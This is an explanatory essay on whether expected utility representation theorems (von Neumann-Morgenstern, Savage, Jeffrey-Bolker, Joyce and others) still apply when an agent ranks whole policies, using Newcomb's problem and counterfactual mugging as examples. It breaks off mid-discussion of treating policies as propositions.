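# Do expected utility representation theorems survive the move from actions to policies?

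## What is the difference between choosing an action and choosing a policy?

Decision theory studies how an agent, usually a person, should choose when it doesn't know what the choice will bring about. Most decision theorists accept the rule that the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility. Much of the argument for this rule comes from representation theorems, which are proofs that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as following it. People usually apply these theorems to single actions, which an agent evaluates using its beliefs at the time. But an agent can also choose a policy, which is a rule set in advance that assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. Usually, choosing a policy leads to the same actions as choosing them one at a time. In some cases, though, the best policy calls for an action that looks plainly bad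 when the time comes to take it, and it is then less clear what the theorems establish.

### Preference, lotteries and expected utility

An agent that prefers A to B finds A more desirable, or more worth choosing. If an agent can compare any two options in a finite set, and its comparisons are never circular, we can assign each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. These numbers represent only the order of the options, which is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), one gamble has even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another has even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Their averages are 3 and 2.5. Renumbering the 5 as 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5. The second gamble now has the higher average, although the agent's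 preferences among the outcomes have not changed.

Lotteries supply the missing information. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to one. Suppose someone likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most as a holiday. To find out how far up the scale Bangkok lies, offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the odds until the person is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, then on a scale with Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

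EU(lottery) = Σ p(x) · u(x)

For the holiday lottery this gives 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4, the same as Bangkok.

This way of measuring takes for granted that people value lotteries by their expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern removed the assumption. They began with bare preferences among lotteries and asked which preferences fit the formula. Their answer has four axioms:

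- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds A at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, it finds A at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A, otherwise C, to the same chance of B, otherwise C.

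The expected utility theorem relies mainly on the independence axiom. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li 2025), which gives a version of the theorem that a computer can check line by line, illustrates the axiom with lotteries over three prizes. An agent prefers a lottery with chances (0.7, 0.3, 0) to one with chances (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Each is then given weight 0.6 in a mixture with a third lottery, (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), which has weight 0.4. The results are (0.46, 0.22, 0.32) and (0.34, 0.16, 0.50), and independence requires the agent to prefer the first. The added part is the same in both mixtures, so it should not favour either. Critics attack this axiom more than the other three.

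According to the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, an agent's preferences among lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof generalizes the holiday example. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0. Continuity implies that each outcome in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and worst outcomes, and the outcome's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble. Independence implies that a lottery stays equally good when every prize in it is replaced by its equivalent gamble. The overall chance of the best outcome is then equal to the lottery's expected utility, and an agent that obeys the axioms prefers a higher chance of the best outcome to a lower one.

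The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we had assigned 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff, Bangkok would have come out at 4, and every preference among lotteries would be the same. The theorem fixes utility only up to scale and zero point, which can vary as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Any other utility function whose expected value represents the same preferences has the form a · u + b, where a > 0.

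The theorem does not describe how the agent reaches its decisions. The post *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) explains that theorems of this family start from assumptions about preferences and prove that expected utility maximisation can represent those preferences. An agent could therefore satisfy the axioms without ever multiplying a probability by a utility. The theorem also covers only gambles with given probabilities, whereas a mountaineer deciding whether to try for the summit has to rely on her own beliefs about the weather. Later theorems, including Leonard Savage's (1954), therefore derive both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences.

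### Newcomb's problem

Once the probabilities are the agent's own, they can depend on which option she chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, and concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to hold the chance of passing fixed when studying would raise it. An expected utility calculation needs the probability of each outcome on the supposition that the agent takes the option in question. A rule called a supposition function supplies these probabilities, and the same encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two basic accounts of it.

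Evidential decision theory uses ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely the outcome is given the news that the agent has taken the option. Causal decision theory counts only what the option would bring about. The two agree about the student, since studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it. They disagree about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and named after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. It may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

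| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes, and utility is measured in dollars. The evidential calculation gives 0.99 · 1,000,000 = $990,000 for one box and 0.99 · 1,000 + 0.01 · 1,001,000 = $11,000 for both, so an evidential agent takes one box. A causal agent reasons that the contents are already settled. If p is its probability that the million is there, one box is worth 1,000,000p and both are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so it takes both because they are worth $1,000 more whatever p is.

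Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, show that the evidential and causal formulas differ in only one term. If the state s is the hidden contents of the box and a is the agent's action, the evidential agent weighs outcomes by P(s | a) and the causal agent by P(s). They also argue that the problem is less exotic than it looks, because when the stakes are high the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. At the payoffs above, the evidential calculation favours taking one box when the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

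Philosophers have not settled the matter. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and his co-authors cite, 31.4% favoured taking two boxes and 21.3% favoured taking one. Those who take one box point out that they end up richer. Those who take both reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and they offer other cases in which the evidential answer looks foolish. In one, a parasite makes people fond of cats, and an evidential agent refuses to stroke a kitten because doing so would be evidence that it is infected, even though stroking a kitten cannot cause infection.

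Some causal theorists concede that someone who expects to meet the predictor would do well to cultivate a disposition to take one box, because the predictor will respond to that disposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that acquiring the disposition is rational but acting on it is not. An agent's disposition and the act it produces can therefore be assessed separately, with different verdicts.

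### Policies

A policy is an exact version of "what the agent was set to do", a function from observations to actions. In the setting of Everitt and colleagues, where an agent acts many times, the function takes the whole history so far and returns the next action. Suppose someone will hear a forecast of sun, cloud or rain and then take an umbrella or leave it. There are two possible actions for each of the three forecasts, so there are 2 · 2 · 2 = 8 policies. Two of them ignore the forecast, by always or never taking the umbrella, and the other six depend on it. With ten possible forecasts there would be 1,024 policies.

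An agent can judge an option ex ante, before the observation arrives, or ex post, after it. In the umbrella case, the timing makes no difference. The expected utility of a policy is a sum with one term per forecast, and each term depends only on the action that the policy assigns to that forecast. The agent can pick the best of the eight policies in the morning, or wait for the forecast and pick the best action, and it will do the same thing either way. The two methods agree only because what the agent would have done on a forecast of rain changes nothing on a day when the forecast is sun.

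### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a thought experiment posted on the online forum LessWrong, removes this feature. Omega, an honest and reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns of the game only after the coin has come up tails, and it will never meet Omega again.

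Only one observation calls for a decision, the request for money, so there are two policies.

| Policy | Heads (probability 1/2) | Tails (probability 1/2) | Expected value ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Evaluated before the toss, the paying policy is worth 0.5 · 10,000 − 0.5 · 100 = $4,950 and the refusing policy is worth $0. After the toss, the agent knows that the coin fell tails. Paying now costs $100 and brings nothing, since the agent could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had fallen heads. If the agent had known of the game beforehand, it could have committed itself to paying, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused. Nesov's set-up rules out such a commitment, and he left open whether giving up the $100 is an example of winning.

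Causal and evidential agents, which choose differently in Newcomb's problem, both refuse to pay here, because once the agent is certain of tails, paying neither causes a prize nor is evidence of one. (An agent that suspects it may itself be a simulation inside Omega's prediction could reason otherwise.) This change of mind also differs from the usual sort. Everitt and colleagues attribute time inconsistency, where an agent drops its plan even though events went as foreseen, to bad planning. For example, an agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead keeps bringing new rewards into view. The agent in Nesov's story wants money throughout and has made no error about the coin; it has only learned how the coin fell.

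An updateful agent evaluates its options using beliefs revised by what it has seen. After tails, it compares −$100 with $0 and keeps its money. An updateless agent evaluates policies using its prior beliefs, the ones it had before the observation, and carries out the best policy. It compares $4,950 with $0 and pays. The idea goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), which appeared on the same forum five months after Nesov's post. Dai pictured the agent as a program and the world as a larger program that calls it. In counterfactual mugging, the world calls the agent's program after tails, when Omega asks for the money, and after heads Omega predicts what the same program would return. Choosing the output "pay" therefore determines both the agent's response and Omega's prediction, provided that the prediction tracks the agent closely enough. With these payoffs, paying is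 the better policy if the prediction is more than 50.5% accurate.

Dai's first version did not revise beliefs, but it still chose one output for the input received. A later version chooses a whole mapping from inputs to outputs. McAllister (2011) describes the procedure in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*. Before using any input, the agent computes the expected utility of every mapping f and finds the best one, f\*. On receiving input X, it returns f\*(X). Only the later version matches the definition of updateless choice above.

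An updateless agent does respond to evidence, though its name can suggest otherwise. In Dai's second example, the agent watches balls being drawn one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw it states the probability that the next ball is red, and it receives a score that rewards accuracy. The best policy is to state the share of red balls among those left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. An agent that revises its beliefs in the ordinary way gives the same answers. The updateless agent uses its observations to select which part of the policy applies, but its calculation still includes the possibilities that those observations rule out.

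An updateless agent's choices therefore depend heavily on its prior. One reader replied to Nesov by proposing a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those agents that would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability q and otherwise face Omega's coin toss. A policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000q, so paying is better only if q is below about 0.33. An agent that has met Omega and seen tails may find it odd that its choice should still depend on how likely it once was to meet No-mega, which no longer matters to an updateful agent.

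Both agents may maximise expected utility, but one ranks actions ex post, using its beliefs after the observation, while the other ranks policies ex ante, using its beliefs before it. James Joyce's 1999 representation theorem, the best known for causal decision theory, is usually taken to concern the first kind of ranking. The question is whether that theorem and its relatives still hold when the options are whole policies, fixed before any observation. That means asking whether there is good reason for preferences among policies to obey the axioms and, if so, whether the resulting expected utilities settle what the agent should do once the coin has come up tails.

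## What does Joyce's theorem prove, and what does it leave open?

In the 1990s, James Joyce thought that evidential decision theory had the best representation theorem in the field, proved by the mathematician Ethan Bolker in 1966, and that causal decision theory had no adequate one. Joyce (1999) extended Bolker's theorem to remove this advantage in "A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory", chapter 7 of *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory*. The extended theorem can serve as a foundation for both theories, so it cannot settle which is right.

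### Savage's acts, states and outcomes

Bolker's theorem was itself an alternative to Leonard Savage's. Savage kept three kinds of thing apart. Outcomes are what the agent cares about. States are features of the world that she cannot control and is unsure of. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state, so that going for a stroll without an umbrella assigns "miserable wet stroll" to rain and "very comfortable stroll" to dry weather. The expected utility of an act f is

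U(f) = Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

Savage derived the probabilities from the agent's preferences among bets. If she would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, she presumably thinks heads more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the six axioms he needed, which in plain words are:

- The agent can compare any two acts, and her comparisons are transitive.
- If two acts have the same outcomes in some states, her preference between them depends only on the other states. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
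- A better outcome is better in whichever state it occurs.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- She is not indifferent between all acts.
- It is possible to divide the states so finely that changing an act's outcome in any one small part never overturns a strict preference.

Savage proved from these axioms that exactly one probability function fits the agent's preferences, together with a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point.

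The agent must have preferences over every function from states to outcomes, and some of these functions make no sense. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so by the third axiom the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But then one of the functions assigns that outcome to a state where the weather is cold.

The formula also uses the same P(s) for every act, which is reasonable only if the agent's acts don't affect how likely the states are. Someone deciding whether to give up smoking can't use how long she will live as her states, because smoking shortens life. She has to use others, such as how her body would react to tobacco. To choose suitable states for her, we need to know which ones she believes are independent of her acts, but Savage hoped to derive her beliefs from her preferences.

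### Jeffrey and Bolker's ranking of propositions

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) drops the division into acts, states and outcomes. The agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true, and an act is simply a proposition that she can make true. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the mutually exclusive ways in which p could be true, the desirability of p is

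des(p) = Σ P(pᵢ | p) · des(pᵢ)

Since the probabilities are conditional on p, we don't have to find states that are independent of the act. It also makes no difference how finely we divide p. Suppose tomorrow will be sunny with probability 0.2, cloudy with probability 0.4 or stormy with probability 0.4, and the agent values these at 2, 0 and −1. Tomorrow is then worth 0.2 · 2 + 0.4 · 0 + 0.4 · (−1) = 0. If we divide it only into "sun" and "no sun", "no sun" is worth −0.5, and the total is still 0.2 · 2 + 0.8 · (−0.5) = 0. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance. He thinks every theory of rational choice must have it, because people facing real decisions never describe their outcomes in full detail. Savage's formula is sure to give the right answer only when the outcomes include everything the agent cares about.

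Bolker found conditions under which some probability function and some desirability function represent a ranking of this kind. He assumed that it is always possible to divide a proposition further, and that the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. He also needed two less familiar axioms:

- Averaging: if p and q cannot both be true, "p or q" lies between them in the ranking, and is level with both if they are level with each other.
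- Impartiality: take two equally good propositions p and q that cannot both be true, and a third, r, that is better or worse than they are and incompatible with both. If the agent is indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r" for one such r, she is indifferent for every such r.

Averaging is related to the independence axiom but weaker, and has obvious appeal. Impartiality is harder to motivate, and Jeffrey admitted that "The axiom is there because we need it". It does work as a test of whether p and q are equally likely. Suppose p and q are each worth 0, while r is worth 10 and has probability 0.2. If p also has probability 0.2, "p or r" is worth 5. If q has probability only 0.05, "q or r" is worth 8, because r makes up more of it. An agent who is indifferent between "p or r" and "q or r" must therefore think p and q equally likely, and should stay indifferent if r is swapped for something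 else.

Bolker's result is weaker than Savage's in one respect. The same preferences usually fit many pairs of probability and desirability functions. If we set the desirability of a certain truth at 0, and (P, des) is one pair that fits, then so is

P′(X) = P(X) · (1 + c · des(X))

des′(X) = des(X) · (1 + c) / (1 + c · des(X))

for any number c that keeps 1 + c · des(X) safely above zero for every X. With c = 0.5, the weather example becomes:

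| | Sun | Cloud | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Original desirability | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| New probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| New desirability | 1.5 | 0 | −3 |

Both versions rank "sun or storm" level with "cloud", and they agree on every other comparison too. But a storm is twice as likely as sun in the first version and half as likely in the second, and we cannot tell from the agent's preferences which she believes. Only unbounded preferences, which set no limit on how good or bad things can get, avoid this problem, and Joyce thinks there are strong reasons for a rational agent not to have them.

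### A second ranking, for beliefs

Many theorists took this as a reason to prefer Savage's theory. Joyce thinks it shows that nobody should expect to infer an agent's beliefs from her preferences. He argues that theories that obtain a unique probability function do so by assuming an implausibly rich set of options. For any two events, however different, the agent must have one prospect that depends on the first event and another that depends on the second, with exactly matching desirabilities.

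Joyce also rejects the proposal that a rational agent has only the beliefs her preferences reveal. On this view, a person with bounded preferences could have no opinion about whether sun or a storm was more likely, though she might acquire one if she cared more about the weather. Joyce finds this absurd, and points out that a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely.

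Without that proposal, axioms on preference alone allow incoherent beliefs. The agent in the weather example could think sun more likely than a storm and also think "no sun" more likely than "no storm". No probability function can represent both opinions, but neither would conflict with her preferences.

Joyce therefore gives the agent two rankings, one for how much she would welcome a proposition and one for how confident she is of it. The theorem for these two rankings closes chapter 4 of his book. The preference ranking must satisfy the Jeffrey-Bolker axioms above. The confidence ranking must satisfy four conditions due to Bruno de Finetti and a fifth due to the Uruguayan mathematician Cesáreo Villegas:

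- The agent can compare any two propositions for likelihood.
- Her comparisons are transitive.
- A logical truth is more likely than a contradiction.
- If Z is incompatible with both X and Y, then "X or Z" is at least as likely as "Y or Z" exactly when X is at least as likely as Y.
- If X₁, "X₁ or X₂", "X₁ or X₂ or X₃" and so on are never more likely than Y, however far the series goes, then neither is the disjunction of the whole infinite series.

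Two further conditions tie the rankings together:

- Nullity: the agent treats X as no more likely than a contradiction exactly when there is some Y for which "Y or X" is level with Y in her preferences although X and Y are not level.
- A new form of impartiality: let Z be better than X and Y and incompatible with both, and let X be at least as good as Y. If "Y or Z" is nevertheless better than "X or Z", the agent must think X at least as likely as Y, since X dilutes the good prospect more. A mirror-image rule applies when Z is worse than both.

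The theorem uses five axioms on preference, five on belief and two that connect them, counting completeness and transitivity separately. If an agent satisfies all twelve, exactly one probability function fits both rankings, and the desirability function is unique up to scale and zero point, as in Savage's theorem. The proof starts with any pair that Bolker's theorem supplies and finds the one value of c at which the resulting probabilities match the confidence ranking. For instance, if the agent in the weather example thinks a storm is more likely than sun, that rules out the second pair in the table.

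### Belief and preference under a supposition

So far these are beliefs and preferences that the agent simply has. Causal and evidential theorists agree that she should judge each act on the supposition that she performs it, and disagree about how to suppose. Chapter 7 covers both by making belief under a supposition and preference under a supposition the basic notions. Joyce writes prob(X || C) for the probability of X on the supposition that C, and requires three things of any supposition function:

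- Coherence: for each C, the numbers prob(X || C) obey the laws of probability.
- Certainty: prob(C || C) = 1.
- Regularity: prob(X || C) is never less than prob(C & X), the probability that the agent already gives to C and X together.

For each supposition C, her beliefs and preferences given C must also meet the demands that the earlier theorem places on beliefs and preferences in general. The representation then takes the form

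des(X || C) = Σ [prob(ω & X || C) / prob(X || C)] · des(ω)

where ω ranges over complete descriptions of how the world might be. This is Jeffrey's formula with suppositional probabilities in place of ordinary ones. The last term, des(ω), does not mention C, so a completely described world is equally good whatever the agent supposes. She can therefore compare acts that she evaluates under different suppositions. Joyce's decision rule is to choose an act A only if des(A || A) is at least as great as des(B || B) for every alternative B. Because A is certain on the supposition that A, the formula simplifies to

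des(A || A) = Σ prob(ω || A) · des(ω)

This is the ordinary expected utility of A, with the supposition function providing the probabilities.

One way to suppose C is to condition on it, using prob(X | C). The formula then gives evidential decision theory. Another way is imaging, a method due to the philosopher David Lewis. To image on C, the agent moves the probability of each possible world where C is false to the most similar world (or worlds) where C is true. If similarity reflects the causal facts, the formula gives causal decision theory.

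Conditioning and imaging give different probabilities in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor is again right 99% of the time, and the agent thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both. She then gives probability 0.495 to taking one box with the million there, 0.495 to taking both without it, and 0.005 to each of the two cases where the predictor is wrong. Conditioning on taking one box discards the cases where she takes both and rescales the others, so the million has probability 0.99. Imaging on taking one box changes only her choice and keeps the contents as they are, so the million has probability 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5.

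| | Conditioning | Imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the million, supposing one box | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the million, supposing both boxes | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Value of taking one box | $990,000 | $500,000 |
| Value of taking both boxes | $11,000 | $501,000 |

Both methods satisfy coherence, certainty and regularity, and so does any weighted average of them, though nobody defends such an average. An agent who gave conditioning a weight of w and imaging the rest would assign the million a probability of 0.5 + 0.49w on the supposition that she takes one box, and 0.5 − 0.49w on the supposition that she takes both. She would take one box whenever w exceeded about 0.001. The supposition function is therefore a free parameter of the theory, and rival decision theories, including those designed for policies, use different supposition functions.

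The uniqueness result does not remove this freedom. It establishes that an agent whose rankings obey the axioms has definite degrees of belief. The free parameter concerns which rankings she should have under each supposition, and the theorem takes those rankings as given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem yields causal or evidential decision theory depending on how one interprets the probabilities in the formula.

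Joyce reaches the same conclusion. He writes that the two theories agree that "all value is news value viewed from some epistemic perspective" and disagree only about which perspective is suited to evaluating acts. He is a causal theorist, but in that paper he states his preference without arguing for it, and it does not follow from the axioms.

He also separates what he calls pure rationality, which concerns the beliefs and desires an agent may have, from the theory of choice, which concerns what she may do given them. The axioms belong to pure rationality and the decision rule to the theory of choice. None of the axioms listed above specifies which propositions count as options, or whether a whole policy could be one. They also don't connect the agent's rankings before an observation with her rankings after it, so she could satisfy all of them both before and after the coin toss in counterfactual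 mugging and still reverse her view of paying.

### Two theorems built for causal theory

Joyce's was not the first representation theorem for causal decision theory. Armendt (1986), in *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, had supplied one for a version of the theory due to the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In Skyrms's version the agent lists the possible combinations K₁, K₂ and so on of all the relevant factors outside her influence. She works out how good an act A would be under each, and weights the results by how likely she thinks each combination is:

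U(A) = Σⱼ P(Kⱼ) · Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | A & Kⱼ) · U(A & Kⱼ & Cᵢ)

Here the Cᵢ are the possible consequences. The weight on Kⱼ is P(Kⱼ), not P(Kⱼ | A), so being evidence of good circumstances doesn't raise an act's expected utility.

Armendt illustrates the rule with an old story about smoking. A gene causes both a fondness for cigarettes and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The agent values the pleasure of a cigarette at 2 and cancer at −1,000. With the probabilities Armendt chooses, the evidential formula gives about −738 for smoking and −260 for refraining, so an evidential agent refrains. With Skyrms's formula, the value of smoking is a little under 2 higher than that of refraining whether or not she has the gene, so she should smoke whatever she believes about her genes.

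Critics had complained that Skyrms's theory lacked a representation theorem, and that an agent would need a subtle understanding of causation to pick out the right Ks. Armendt answered both complaints with conditional preferences, which are preferences the agent has now under some hypothesis. They differ from preferences for conjunctions. Someone may strongly prefer having medical insurance on the hypothesis that she is in hospital, without wanting to be in hospital on the hypothesis that she has insurance. In the story, the hypothesis that she smokes makes smoking look worse, because it suggests that she has the gene. But once she assumes that she has the gene, the further hypothesis that she smokes makes no difference. Armendt uses this as the test of a suitable K. Given K, adding the hypothesis that the agent does A must not change how she values A. We can then find the Ks by examining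 her preferences, without first defining causation.

Joyce adapts a 1973 theorem by Peter Fishburn, using eleven axioms. Several are familiar requirements of ordering, continuity and averaging, which he applies to lotteries over propositions under each hypothesis. Two others are strong assumptions about how varied the agent's preferences are. Under one, no hypothesis makes everything better than an incompatible hypothesis would. Together the axioms guarantee a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to scale and zero point.

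Armendt concedes that no human being has preferences over all these lotteries, and suggests that rational preferences need only be extendible to a system that covers them all. Joyce, by contrast, counts Fishburn's theorem among those that achieve uniqueness through implausible assumptions. Armendt's theorem also favours causal decision theory somewhat less than its title suggests. It assigns taking both boxes its causal value, but it also assigns a value to taking both boxes on the hypothesis that one takes both. If the consequences are suitably described, this second value is the evidential one, so an evidential theorist could accept the axioms and recommend maximising it.

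Halpern and Piermont, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, recover the agent's causal beliefs instead of assuming them. They describe the world with variables, some of which take their values from outside the model while equations determine the rest. An action is an intervention that sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual equation. Agents can also combine interventions into conditional ones of the form "if this is true, do A, otherwise do B", which are simple policies.

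In their example, a central bank can set the interest rate high (1) or low (0) without knowing whether growth will be high (1) or low (0). The bank believes that inflation equals 1 − rate and that employment equals 1 − rate · (1 − growth), and its utility is twice employment minus inflation. A high rate therefore gives a utility of 2 if growth is high and 0 if growth is low, while a low rate gives 1 either way. If q is the probability of high growth, the bank prefers the high rate when 2q > 1. The conditional action "set the rate high if growth is high, otherwise low" has an expected utility of 1 + q, which is higher than that of either fixed rate unless the bank is certain about growth.

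Conversely, the theorem shows that if preferences among interventions satisfy the axioms, then some set of equations, probability function over the outside variables and utility function together represent them. The agent's causal beliefs correspond to patterns of indifference. For example, a bank that is indifferent between raising the rate and raising the rate while also forcing inflation down behaves as if it believed that raising the rate already brings inflation down. Halpern and Piermont also characterise when the causal model is unique. One limitation is that their agent may be uncertain about the outside variables but not about the equations.

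This theorem cannot decide between causal and evidential theory, because it describes every agent in causal terms. Suppose someone takes one box because she regards the predictor as infallible. Her preference fits a model in which her choice causes the box to be filled, so an observer using this method could conclude that she has strange beliefs about causation, even though she would say that she has ordinary causal beliefs and a different decision theory.

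### Does decision theory need these theorems?

All this work assumes that a decision theory is better with a representation theorem. Joyce holds that it is incomplete without one. Maximising expected utility is a demand on the agent's attitudes as a whole, and a representation theorem shows what that demand requires of particular beliefs and desires. Someone who doubts the general rule can then say which axiom she rejects, such as averaging or the sure-thing principle.

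Theorists often want to go further and argue that everyone ought to maximise expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this argument in three premises: (1) the axioms are requirements of rationality; (2) anyone who obeys them can be represented as having probabilities and utilities and as preferring what has more expected utility; and (3) anyone who can be represented in this way really has those attitudes. The theorems prove only the second premise.

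The third premise is open to an objection. If we can represent an agent as maximising Σ p · u, we can also give her "degrees of belief" b = p² and say that she maximises Σ √b · u. These degrees of belief are not probabilities, since the two sides of a fair coin get 1/4 each and add up to 1/2, but both descriptions predict exactly the same preferences. Her preferences alone therefore give us no reason to favour the first description over the second. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011), argue that the theorems can't be used to explain what degrees of belief and utilities are or to justify the rule of maximising expected utility.

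Orthodox theorists construct probabilities and utilities from preferences. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (2014), Kenny Easwaran instead starts with probabilities and utilities and asks which preferences they support. His most basic principle, dominance, is that one act is better than another if it turns out better in every state. He adds conditions under which an agent should be indifferent between two acts, and recovers the recommendations of expected utility theory. The approach also handles some cases in which expected utilities are infinite or undefined.

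Defenders of the orthodox approach have several replies. They can stipulate that having certain degrees of belief and utilities just means having the corresponding preferences, but they must then explain why this description is more useful than the one with squares and square roots. They can treat probabilities and utilities as precise scientific replacements for our loose notions of belief and desire, though Meacham and Weisberg think they are poorly suited to that role. Or they can say that independent facts about the agent's beliefs rule out the unwanted descriptions.

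Joyce's theorem fits the last reply best. He never tries to derive belief from preference, and his confidence ranking is the kind of independent fact that the reply needs, so the objection is much stronger against Savage than against him. It still has some force, because an agent's comparative beliefs and preferences do not by themselves show that she ought to maximise anything, and at least one of the axioms, impartiality, is included largely because it helps to prove the result.

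But Easwaran's approach does not avoid the dispute over Newcomb's problem. If the states are "the million is there" and "the million is not there", taking both boxes dominates taking one. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", neither choice dominates, since taking one box is better in the first state and taking both is better in the second. To apply dominance, we must decide which states to hold fixed while we compare the options, and Joyce's theorem leaves that same choice to the supposition function.

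## Can a policy be one of the options the theorem ranks?

In January 2024 a LessWrong post about agents that choose policies cited Joyce's theorem. The writer had not been able to see the original, and said in a footnote that they assumed the theorem "still makes sense" for an agent that optimises its whole policy instead of its next action. After another user put a copy of the chapter online, the writer looked at it and commented that the axioms seemed to place no limits on what an agent may choose between, so the options could just as well be policies. The writer also proposed adding a requirement that the rankings of actions and policies agree.

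The comment is right about Joyce's axioms. But a theorem can rank a policy only if the policy is the kind of object its axioms are about, which may be a lottery, a function from states to outcomes, or a proposition, depending on the theorem. In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a coin, asks for $100 on tails, and on heads gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid. We can write this problem in all three ways, but the paying policy ranks highest in only some of them.

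### Policies as lotteries and as acts

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's framework, a policy is a lottery once we know the probability of each outcome if the agent adopted it. The paying policy is a lottery with equal chances of +$10,000 and −$100, and the refusing policy is a lottery that gives $0 for certain. The axioms cover every lottery over these three prizes, including these two. An agent who values money linearly ranks the paying policy first because its expected value is $4,950, compared with $0 for refusing.

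This is easy only because the theorem takes the probability of each prize as given. The difficult part is working out beforehand that an agent who pays would receive $10,000 on heads. A lottery also doesn't record what the agent will learn or when. After tails, she chooses between two other lotteries, −$100 for certain and $0 for certain. The independence axiom would require this choice to match her choice of policy if both policies had the same prize on heads, but they don't.

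For Savage, a policy is an act if the states do not depend on which policy the agent has. The coin meets this condition. With heads and tails as the states, the paying policy is the function that assigns +$10,000 to heads and −$100 to tails, and its expected utility is again $4,950. Now suppose we describe the states more fully, and include what Omega predicts:

| | Heads, Omega expects payment | Heads, Omega expects refusal | Tails |
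|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying | $10,000 | $0 | −$100 |
| Policy of refusing | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |

Savage's formula uses the same probabilities for both rows. If p is the chance that Omega expects payment when the coin lands heads, paying is worth 5,000p − 50 and refusing is worth 5,000p, so refusing is better by $50 whatever p is. The formula goes wrong here because Omega's prediction depends on the policy. We can fix this by leaving the prediction out of the states, but then we need it to fill in the outcomes. We can't assign $10,000 to heads for one policy and $0 for the other without already knowing what Omega would predict in each case.

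### Policies as propositions

In Jeffrey's and Joyce's theories, the agent ranks propositions, so the quickest way to include a policy is to express it as a proposition, such as "my policy is to pay". Joyce's formula then applies unchanged. If Omega's prediction depends on the policy under the supposition function, the policy of paying is worth $4,950.

The LessWrong comment is correct on this reading, but the reading doesn't connect the policy to the actions, because "my policy is to pay" and "I pay now" are just two different propositions in the axioms. The philosopher Gerard Rothfus took up this problem in a 2020 dissertation, *The Logic of Planning*. Dynamic consistency concerns plans for what to do at each point, but Jeffrey's theory ranks propositions, so Rothfus first had to build the plans out of propositions. The natural way to do this is with conditionals, so the paying policy becomes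 "if the coin lands heads, I take whatever Omega gives me, and if it lands tails, I pay".

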